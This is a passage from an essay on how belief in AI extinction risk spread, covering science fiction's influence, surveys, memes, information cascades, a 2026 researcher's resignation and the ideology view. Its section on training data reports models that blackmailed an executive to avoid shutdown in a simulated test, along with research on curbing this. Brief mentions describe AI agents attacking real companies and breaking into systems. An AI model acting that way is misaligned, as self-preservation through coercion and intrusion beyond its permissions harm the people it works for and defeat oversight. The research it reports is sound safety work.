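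### Writers and scientists borrowed from each other

The plot and the science influenced each other. Turing cited the novel *Erewhon* in his 1951 broadcast. Good, the first person to describe runaway machine intelligence, remarked in his 1965 paper that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Kubrick then hired him and Marvin Minsky as advisers on *2001*, so Good had some influence on the most famous murderous computer in film. Clarke's novel names both men as the scientists who worked out, in an imagined 1980s, how to grow neural networks automatically.

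Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote novels. In his 1993 paper on superhuman intelligence, he suggested that science fiction writers were the first to sense that it was coming. When they tried to write realistic stories about future technology, they found that beyond a certain point they couldn't imagine what a greater intelligence would do. Yudkowsky came across the idea as a teenager in a collection of Vinge's stories. This is the clearest link between fiction and the network that later spread the extinction claim, but the idea made him enthusiastic about superintelligence long before he feared it.

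In Clarke's 1964 story "Dial F for Frankenstein", the world's telephone network becomes conscious and seizes control, yet Tim Berners-Lee has named the story as one of his inspirations for the World Wide Web.

Elon Musk fits the account better. He has said he gets nightmares from Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a deranged computer kills all but five people and tortures the survivors. When CNBC asked him in June 2014 about his investments in AI companies, he brought up *The Terminator* and pointed out that nobody in the film had expected what happened.

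That spring the physicist Stephen Hawking had published an article about AI in the *Independent* with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They tied it to the film *Transcendence*, in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. Although the film did poorly, the article introduced many newspaper readers to the extinction claim. The four had not got their view from the film. They used it because it gave an editor a reason to print an argument about AI that month.

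President Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David in 2023, according to the Associated Press. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which tricks a submarine crew into sinking their own vessel. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October. By then he had also seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and heard a demonstration of voice cloning, though the anecdote is often told as if the film caused the order.

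### Where the plots and the technical argument part ways

If believers had simply absorbed the films, their argument ought to resemble the films. On several points it doesn't.

| | Typical film plot | Technical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | The machine hates people, fears them or wants its freedom. | The machine has no feelings about people. They die because it is pursuing some other goal. |
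| Consciousness | The machine "wakes up", and the rebellion follows. | Consciousness makes no difference. What counts is how capable the machine is and what it aims at. |
| Length of the struggle | People fight back for years. | There may be no struggle, because people notice too late. |
| Who wins | Humans, usually, and narrowly. | The machine, if it is far more capable than people. |

HAL and Colossus are closer to the right-hand column than most film AIs, because both pursue a task that people gave them and resist when people try to stop them. The films also tend to give the machine humanoid soldiers, whereas someone who takes the technical argument seriously would expect a superintelligence to choose something more efficient, such as an engineered disease.

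Screenwriters have good reasons for these changes, since a film needs a villain with a motive and a fight the hero might win. Films don't show everyone suddenly dying without warning, because there would be no plot, so people rarely picture such an outcome and may judge it less likely than they should. Bostrom calls this "good-story bias". If he is right, a lifetime of films about robot wars could make people too optimistic, since humanity survives in nearly all of them.

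Yudkowsky complained in a 2007 essay on Overcoming Bias that when he raised the subject of advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He called this the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. Authors choose events because they make a good story, so a film is no evidence of how likely its events are. People who don't believe the film can still be misled by it, because someone who starts by asking whether AI will be like the Terminator has already narrowed the discussion to one possibility out of a great many, and may never think of the others.

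Yudkowsky has written fiction himself, and not only about Harry Potter. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, tells an invented story about an AI called Sable. This is consistent with the 2007 essay as long as readers treat the story as an illustration, but people often remember a book for such stories.

Believers also complain that the films make their claim easy to laugh at. Newspapers have long illustrated articles about AI with stills of the Terminator's metal skeleton, even when the news was a modest technical advance. Tegmark has joked that articles about evil, conscious robots are impressive because they summarise the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. A sceptic who has rejected the plot of *The Terminator* may think he has also answered Bostrom's argument. It is hard to know how often this happens, since the evidence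 is mostly believers' accounts of conversations that went badly.

### Experiments and surveys on the effect of fiction

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young tested whether films affect opinions of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, in a 2018 paper in *International Studies Quarterly*. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting Hollywood to frighten people. Carpenter and Young explain in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the respondents got the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when they gave their opinions. The researchers also tested whether using the words "killer robots" in the survey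 affected the answers.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter had also found that the "killer robots" label did not alter support for a ban. When asked to explain their views in their own words, people gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

The exception was the most devoted fans, people who had seen a great many science fiction films. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more strongly so when the film questions came first. Their greater opposition is only a correlation, since fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their politics. The effect of question order is better evidence, because the order was random. It suggests that fans' memories of the films influence their opinions, at least while the films are fresh in their minds.

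Young and Carpenter conclude that fiction has little effect on the public because fans are a small minority, but that may not be true in AI laboratories. If engineers watch and read more science fiction than other people, which seems likely, it might have influenced the people who build AI more than voters. But the experiment did not sample engineers, and opposing a weapon is very different from believing that AI could end humanity.

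Fiction can also make people more comfortable with robots. The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others an unrelated film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what such robots were, and people with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected and more open to them. The researchers argue that science fiction gives meaning to technologies that people would otherwise find disconcerting. The effect presumably depends largely on which film people see.

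For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in Britain to find out how widely the public knew and believed the stories. They asked those who had heard of AI about four hopes and four fears, including "uprising", the fear that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of those asked, 44 per cent had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, 45 per cent were concerned about it, 30 per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely. Only about a fifth expected it to affect them in their lifetimes. People were more familiar with, and more concerned about, the idea that AI would leave humans dependent on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships.

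The wording matters because a computer can become more powerful than people without killing anyone. The survey therefore shows that the basic story was familiar several years before ChatGPT, but not that people believed computers would kill them.

The researchers also asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots. Most AI has no body, so film and television probably had some influence on those answers. Only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of them named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants his adoptive mother to love him, and two named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider these numbers too small to support a conclusion. People also forget where they picked up an image, so a survey like this could easily miss a real influence.

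*The As-If Machine* (2026) provides less direct evidence. Participants wrote personalised stories with an AI's help about two long-term policy risks, one connected with science funding and the other with satellites. The stories made both risks feel closer, but they changed attitudes less consistently. One possible reason is that people already had firmer views on science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage. If so, films about AI should have influenced opinion most in the decades when AI was rarely in the news.

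*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much larger change in response to argument. Among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard, the median estimated probability of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. Those who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most. An audience with a median of 50 per cent before the talk is hardly typical, and a survey taken just after a talk can't show whether the change lasts. Still, an evening of discussion changed attendees' beliefs, whereas reminding Americans of films they had seen left most of their opinions unchanged.

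Science fiction films also can't explain why so many people began to take warnings about AI seriously in 2023, though they may explain why those warnings were so easy to understand. *The Terminator* was nearly forty years old when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and most adults had known its plot for much of that time without asking their governments to do anything about superintelligence.

### Whether the stories influence the machines

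A newer claim is that stories about hostile AI help make real AI hostile. A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that learns to predict text from a huge amount of writing. Developers then train the model further to play a helpful assistant. Much of the writing is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding that novels and stories make up about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model. If the AIs in this material usually lie, scheme and resist being switched off, a model trained to play an AI might do the same. In March 2025 the researcher Alex Turner wrote an influential essay on this possibility, which he called "self-fulfilling misalignment".

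A possible example comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, in which researchers placed models from several companies in a simulated office. Each model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic said at the time, in its *agentic misalignment* report, that it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

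In May 2026 Anthropic offered an explanation. The Next Web (2026) quoted its researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and the story spread under headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious technical account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They attribute the model's bad behavior mainly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the test gave the model tools and let it act by itself. They think the model, with little to guide it, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name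 other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was slipping into another character.

As a remedy, the researchers had a model write stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should act, cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. But the researchers did not remove the hostile stories and retrain the model, which would have directly tested whether those stories were the cause. Training on chats in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma brought misbehaviour on such tests close to zero without any stories about AI. On 3 October 2026 Silicon Canals (2026) corrected an article that had presented science fiction as a proven cause of the blackmail.

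*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers trained four fairly small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each, varying only the material about AI. The first model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with villains such as HAL. The third got the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behaved badly, and the fourth got the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behaved well. The invented documents made up about 1 per cent of the total. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival at people's expense.

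The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about hostile AI raised this to 51 per cent, filtering lowered it to 31 per cent, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. The extra documents covered the same kinds of scenario as the test questions, so the researchers also tried questions that they hadn't based any documents on. On these, the documents about well-behaved AI still cut the rate from 40 per cent to 6 per cent, but the documents about hostile AI made no difference.

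A model that picked at random between two actions would choose the bad one half the time, so scores of 45 and 51 per cent are hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that good examples help than that bad ones do harm. After the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the model trained on extra stories of hostile AI instead behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour its trainers wanted to remove. Tice and colleagues add that their models were far weaker than commercial ones, that they could afford only one training run for each condition, and that choosing between two written options is not the same as acting.

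Human characters in fiction may influence an AI's behaviour more than hostile machines do. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about ordinary people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character was insulted and began to slip harmful suggestions into otherwise friendly advice. The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it and in none in which the user stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the figure after an insult was below 1 per cent. In further experiments, the model copied rude or dismissive characters less than those who resembled a helpful assistant. If this pattern also holds for the huge collections of text used in ordinary training, a pleasant human adviser with a grudge could be a worse influence than Skynet, which is not much like a helpful assistant.

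Tice and colleagues also could not separate fiction from other writing about AI. Their filter removed news and technical papers as well as novels, and they based one test question on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by forecasters who fear that AI will escape human control. If text about hostile AI does make models behave worse, some of that text was written by people trying to prevent hostile AI.

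## The view that the belief spread as a meme

Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) and gave tunes and catchphrases as examples. He thought ideas evolve roughly as genes do. People change an idea slightly as they pass it on, and they repeat some versions more than others. After many rounds, the versions still in circulation are those that people find easiest to remember and most want to repeat.

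An idea can spread as a meme whether or not it is true. People usually drop a claim when its predictions keep failing, but nobody can test a prediction of human extinction by waiting to see whether it comes true. So if the extinction claim spread as a meme, the versions that spread most widely should be short, vivid, alarming and easy to repeat, even when other versions are more accurate.

Experiments give the general idea some support. In 2001 the psychologists Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg published a study of urban legends, including one about a man who finds a dead rat in his drink. They varied how much he had swallowed before he noticed, and people were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions. But this result concerns disgust rather than fear, and telling a friend a story takes much less commitment than changing career because of AI.

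### Four memes about AI

Bostrom's thought experiment about the paperclip machine takes up only a few sentences of his 2003 paper. Yudkowsky has said that the example may have been his own, and that he had a different version in mind. In his version, the machine ends up with the goal of making a tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip, though nobody asked it for paperclips.

Later versions are more like a story. In O'Connell's *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), a stationery company instructs its AI to make as many paperclips as possible. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski describes a machine that runs a paperclip factory, "becomes sentient" and kills people for the iron in their blood. The motive is memorable but weak, because an adult's body contains only about four grams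 of iron, enough for a few paperclips. Most films about AI need the machine to be sentient, but Bostrom's argument doesn't. People who retell a story from memory tend to replace its odd parts with familiar ones, as the psychologist Frederic Bartlett found in the 1930s when he had British readers retell a Native American legend.

In 2017 the designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is the AI, and hundreds of thousands of people played it within two weeks. An Anthropic employee later sent thousands of paperclips in the shape of OpenAI's logo to OpenAI's office as a prank. The paperclip example is short and vivid, but many people find it ridiculous rather than alarming, which may be why they remember it.

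Roko's basilisk began in July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, even a benevolent one, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to build it. The threat would give them a reason to help now. Since the threat would work only on people who had heard of it, telling someone about the idea might put them in danger. The name refers to a mythical reptile whose gaze kills. Yudkowsky called the post stupid, deleted it and banned the subject from the site for about five years.

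The ban made the idea famous. In 2014 *Slate* called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time". Four years later Musk was about to make the pun "rococo basilisk" when he discovered that the musician Grimes had already made it in a video, and the two began dating. Hardly anyone seems to have believed Roko's argument. People passed it on because it was funny or because somebody had tried to suppress it, so the number of people who repeat an idea is a poor guide to how many believe it. The argument also isn't a version of the extinction claim, since the AI in it punishes people rather than wiping them out.

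The shoggoth comes from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936), in which an ancient race breeds shapeless monsters as slaves and the monsters rebel. At the end of December 2022, a month after ChatGPT came out, a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a rough drawing of two shoggoths. One represented GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other, identical except for a small smiley-face mask, represented the same model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answers people rate highly.

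Tetraspace meant that this training makes a model pleasant to talk to without revealing what is going on underneath. In May 2023 Tetraspace told Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* that the monster stood for something alien, not necessarily evil. By then people in the industry were putting it on stickers and tote bags. Other artists had given it more eyes and teeth, as the memetic account predicts. But some also added a human face between the body and the mask to represent an intermediate stage of training, in which the model imitates examples written by people. The account does not predict this change, which made the drawing more complicated and more accurate.

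The notation p(doom) seems to have started on LessWrong around 2009 and remained an in-joke for over a decade. After the 2023 statement on extinction risk, asking people for their p(doom) became almost common in Silicon Valley and even outside it, according to *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025). Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, put hers at 15 per cent.

A single number is easy to quote, but people tend to leave out its qualifications. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reported that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent applied if there was no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neither Axios nor Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) mentions this condition. If the Journal is correct, many readers mistook a warning about what might happen without action for an unconditional forecast.

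### Explaining success after the fact

These four examples are famous, so of course they have features that help ideas spread. A fairer test would start with a list of ideas made before anyone knew which would spread.

The engineer Eric Drexler coined the phrase "grey goo" in 1986 for a disaster in which microscopic machines copy themselves until they have consumed all life on Earth. The idea is shorter than the paperclip story and at least as alarming. Bill Joy featured it prominently in his 2000 essay, and Michael Crichton published a thriller about swarms of tiny machines two years later. Then people largely lost interest, and in 2004 Drexler said he wished he had never used the term. Nobody had built the self-copying machines by then, whereas language models did later arrive. People may notice a catchy phrase, but they seem to lose interest unless events remind them of it.

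The anthropologist Dan Sperber's more basic objection is that people don't copy ideas as faithfully as cells copy DNA. Cells copy DNA almost perfectly, so a useful mutation can survive for thousands of generations. People work out what the speaker probably meant and rebuild the idea from what they already know, as Ceglowski may have done when he made the paperclip machine sentient. If every retelling changes the idea this much, too little of a good version may be left for selection to work on. Memetics never became an established science, and its main journal closed in 2005 after eight years.

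The account also doesn't fully explain why engineers joined the field. Many of them had read Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's book, which are long, abstract and difficult in places. A joke about paperclips might lead someone to pick up *Superintelligence*, but it doesn't explain why they finished it and changed jobs.

### Ceglowski on clever people

In October 2016, Ceglowski gave a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People" at a web developers' conference in Zagreb. He asked whether superintelligence was "just a memetic hazard", meaning an idea that harms the people who take it in. He thought the length of the argument adds to its danger, because clever people enjoy following a chain of abstract reasoning and trust its conclusion.

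He breaks Bostrom's argument into six premises: minds exist; brains are made of ordinary matter; many other kinds of mind are possible, some much more intelligent than ours; computers can still become far faster; an artificial mind would work at a computer's speed; and it would want to improve itself, whatever its other goals. Someone who accepts these one at a time can conclude that AI could end the world without finding any single step outrageous.

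Ceglowski distrusts his own sense of being convinced. In his twenties, driving home through the forests of Vermont while listening to a late-night radio show about UFOs, he sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, sure that one was about to abduct him. He therefore recommends judging a strange argument from the outside as well as on its merits. If visitors in robes came to the door with an unanswerable case that a UFO was coming, a person could still notice the robes and conclude that they belonged to a cult. He sees similar warning signs among people who fear AI. He says they ask for money, think their cause outweighs malaria and war, and admire one another for having outlandish ideas.

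Ceglowski also disputes the argument on its merits. He argues that great intelligence doesn't guarantee control over less intelligent creatures, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked his cat into a carrier and Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in 1932. His brilliant roommate mostly lay around playing video games, so he thinks a clever machine might not be ambitious.

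The outside view can mislead because true ideas can also have odd supporters. Ceglowski himself opens with the physicists at Los Alamos who wondered whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. He calls this a legitimate concern, though it would have sounded mad to an outsider. The physicists took the inside view and settled the question by calculation. He would reply that they understood nuclear reactions, but nobody understands minds well enough to do an equivalent calculation. In 2016 he could also say that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". This is much less true now that researchers have caught models attempting blackmail in tests and OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company.

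Ceglowski offers no evidence that clever people are more susceptible. They may spend more time around abstract arguments. His own talk has also spread in the way he warns about. He said he wanted to "vaccinate" his audience, and imagined a robot so funny that all of humanity dies laughing. Boing Boing (2016) shared the talk that December. Nearly ten years later, in *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), the same site recommended it again and retold the story of Hawking's cat.

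### A long line of apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor thinks the public was ready to believe in an AI apocalypse long before anyone described one. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, he argues that Western societies have believed since the First World War that technology is about to destroy civilisation, though the technology they fear has changed.

Landau-Taylor finds almost nothing like it earlier. In the nineteenth century some British intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took no notice. After 1918 politicians and writers everywhere began to predict that the next war would end civilisation. The former prime minister Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that air power would wipe out European civilisation. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then bombs designed to poison the whole planet with fallout, and from the 1980s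 a "nuclear winter" in which smoke blocks the sun and crops fail. Fears about industry also changed, from overpopulation in 1968 to exhausted resources and pollution in 1972 and then global warming. When experts discredit one mechanism, or people tire of it, another replaces it. He concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

This improves on ordinary memetics because it covers the audience as well as the idea. But the history he gives only partly supports his conclusion. As he says himself, wealthy countries solved much of the pollution problem by requiring factories to filter and treat their waste, and they wouldn't have done so if nobody had been alarmed. He also treats nuclear winter as largely discredited, although researchers writing in *Nature Food* in 2022 estimated that the famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill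 more than five billion people. And a list of past predictions of human extinction can include only failed ones, because nobody would have survived a correct one to record it.

Even the starting date is open to question. In *Existential Risks in an Age of Science*, Schliesser (2026) points out that the ancient Stoics expected worlds to end repeatedly, based on the best astronomy they had. The Stoics feared nature rather than machines, so Landau-Taylor could still be right about technology. Schliesser also observes that fear of climate change and fear of AI have taken hold in two groups of educated young people that barely overlap, which is harder for Landau-Taylor to explain. If both fears met the same demand, one would expect more people to hold both, or to move from one to the other.

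The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) suggests that some people who talk about their p(doom) enjoy the idea of an apocalypse without believing in it. The article adds that everyone discussed the biologist Paul Ehrlich's overpopulation forecasts, but relatively few experts said they were convinced. The AI case looks different, because many of the people giving the warnings also build the systems.

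### Two models of a belief that spreads by itself

Two academic models explain more exactly how a belief can gain followers without any new evidence.

Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a law professor, described the availability cascade in 1999. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. When they hear a claim often, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. Some also go along with it because they don't want to look foolish or callous, whatever they privately think. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built around buried chemical waste, where they thought the public was far more alarmed than the evidence justified.

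The idea of an information cascade comes from a 1992 paper by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In their model, people who reason correctly can still all end up wrong.

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and people decide one after another whether to endorse it. Each person has a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. They can see earlier people's choices but not those people's hints. If the evidence looks evenly balanced, they go with their own hint.

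The first person follows her hint. So does the second, because if his hint disagrees with her choice, the evidence is tied. If the first two make the same choice, the third person copies them even if her own hint points the other way, because it is one hint against two and there is a 70 per cent chance that the first two are right. The fourth person knows that she would have copied them whatever her hint was, so he learns nothing from her choice. He also has one hint against two, so he copies the others, as does everyone after him.

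If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the third person starts again from nothing. The possible results for each pair are therefore:

- both right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- both wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- one of each, so the next pair starts again: 0.42

A cascade starts as soon as a pair agrees, which happens 58 per cent of the time. The chance that it is a wrong one is 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single hint. Even if a million people join, the cascade reflects only the hints of the two who started it. If 101 people had each voted according to their own hint instead, the majority would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

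Such a cascade is also fragile. After the first two people endorse the claim, somebody might arrive with a hint that is right 90 per cent of the time and points the other way. The first two choices give odds of about 5 to 1 in favour, but her hint gives odds of 9 to 1 against, so she rejects the claim. If the next person knows how good her information is, the evidence is now evenly balanced enough that he will follow his own hint again.

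In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model with students who had to guess which of two urns an experimenter was drawing balls from. Cascades formed in about three-quarters of the rounds in which the draws made one possible. A larger experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts in 2006 shows how much luck can matter. More than 14,000 people listened to 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers divided most of them into eight groups, whose members could see which songs others in their group had downloaded. One song came first in one group and fortieth in another. Very good songs rarely did badly and very bad ones rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

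Neither model implies that the belief is false. In the worked example, 84 per cent of cascades are right, and the process Kuran and Sunstein describe can also spread a true warning. But people in a cascade can't point to the number of believers as further evidence.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned in a seven-post thread on X. In the first post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In another he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade.

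Two other safety researchers had resigned with public warnings but received far less attention. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026.

| Post | Views on X |
|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | about 1 million in the first 48 hours |
| Coxon's first post, September 2026 | over 100 million within days, 169 million by 13 September |
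| Coxon's "could kill us all" post | 24.1 million when Zeteo reproduced it |

Most of these figures come from Lichtenberg's article in *Fortune*, whose journalists used generative AI as a research tool, with an editor checking the result. The figure for Coxon is sound, since Axios also reported more than 110 million views. The developer's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives the total of 169 million and says this is 28 times Leike's, which matches Lichtenberg's 6.1 million but may be based on it. Sharma's figure is the least certain and covers only two days, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the overall pattern. Lichtenberg is more clearly mistaken when he later refers to "over 100 million accounts", because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can produce several. The count also doesn't distinguish people who were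 persuaded from people who scrolled past.

The post with the extinction warning had far fewer views than the first post. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows it with 24.1 million views. But The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* merges the two posts, so the most frightening sentence appears to have had 115 million views.

Other outlets changed the message as they repeated it. Coxon wrote about AI in general, but TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) referred to robots. A Turkish report, TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, changed "by the end of the decade" to "within 10 years", which put the possible end of the world several years later. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but O'Connell's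 column describes him as agreeing with Coxon's assessment, apparently including its 10 per cent chance of extinction. Most of these changes make the story simpler or more dramatic, as the memetic account predicts, though the Turkish one looks like an ordinary mistake.

Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's success may have depended partly on which large accounts happened to repeat his post first. The investor Bill Ackman and the broadcaster Krystal Ball were among those who did, according to TRT Haber. If posts behave like the songs in the 2006 experiment, some of the difference between Coxon's success and Sharma's was probably luck. But the three warnings also differed in content. Leike complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, which sounds like a dispute inside a company. Sharma said that "the world is in peril". Coxon's thread was the only one of the three to say who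 might die, of what, and by when.

Coxon's colleagues also quickly backed him. By the next morning in Europe, Stanciuc (2026) had reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger thought Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Two more of the company's safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported his account. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent unless governments or companies intervened.

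In the information cascade model, later people copy earlier ones because they can't see anyone else's evidence. Hubinger led alignment research at Anthropic and had his own reasons, so he wasn't copying Coxon, and his statement gave the public new information. But Anthropic's researchers read the same papers and talk to one another every day, so agreement among four of them is better evidence than one researcher's view, but much weaker than four strangers reaching the same view separately.

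The politicians fit the model better. Within about two days, Ted Cruz, the Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Few legislators can assess a claim about superintelligence for themselves, so it is reasonable for them to look at what insiders say and what other politicians do. Sanders had been complaining about the Senate's silence since April, so he was not part of this cascade.

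Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans were already angry about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's post, 64 per cent said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity rates. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first three months of the year. People who already disliked the industry would have been quicker to believe the worst claims about it.

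The dates don't fit very well, though. Lichtenberg himself says opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. Sharma resigned in February, just as the anger was building, and few people noticed. Between his resignation and Coxon's, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for slowing development. In the week Coxon left, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. By September, readers therefore had better reasons to take a warning seriously than they'd had in February, and public anger had also grown. One episode isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

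An earlier wave of alarm had faded by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how the warnings of 2023 had given way to people using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. The new wave had not disappeared by November, when Coxon was still in the news. But NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* was mostly about his shares in OpenAI, which he had kept despite calling them "blood money". He also told his audience at Stanford that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave Anthropic and might go back to an AI company. News stories are only a rough sign of public interest, and a weekly count of searches or posts would be better. By the end of that month, a bill to ban superintelligence was before Congress and Anthropic had delayed its next model, so attention to the subject no longer depended on people sharing Coxon's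 thread.

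## The view that it is an ideology or a secular religion

Writers who call the extinction claim an ideology or a religion think it usually comes with a larger set of beliefs about what humans are for, how history ends and who can save the world. Someone can still pass on the paperclip story without changing any other opinion. But if these writers are right, people accept the extinction claim largely because it fits their other beliefs, and less because of evidence about machines.

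Writers who see the belief as part of something larger disagree about what that is. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace it to a group of movements with roots in eugenics. Scholars of religion compare it with Jewish and Christian expectations of the end of the world. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that people who describe a ruthless superintelligence are really describing their own companies, and the psychologist Steven Pinker thinks they are describing a certain kind of man.

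### Gebru and Torres's seven ideologies

Gebru and Torres published their paper in April 2024, in the same issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study of the AI safety community. They had already been using its acronym, TESCREAL, in public for about a year. It stands for seven movements:

| Movement | What its followers believe or want |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. |
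| Extropianism | An optimistic transhumanism, organised around Max More's magazine and mailing list. |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence will transform the world, and people should help to bring it about. |
| Cosmism | Humans should merge with machines, settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe. |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason better, as the community around LessWrong tries to do. |
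| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and argument to do the most good. |
| Longtermism | The long-run future should weigh heavily in moral choices now. |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that they and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space, because they kept listing the same affiliations for every person they discussed. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, helped to found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

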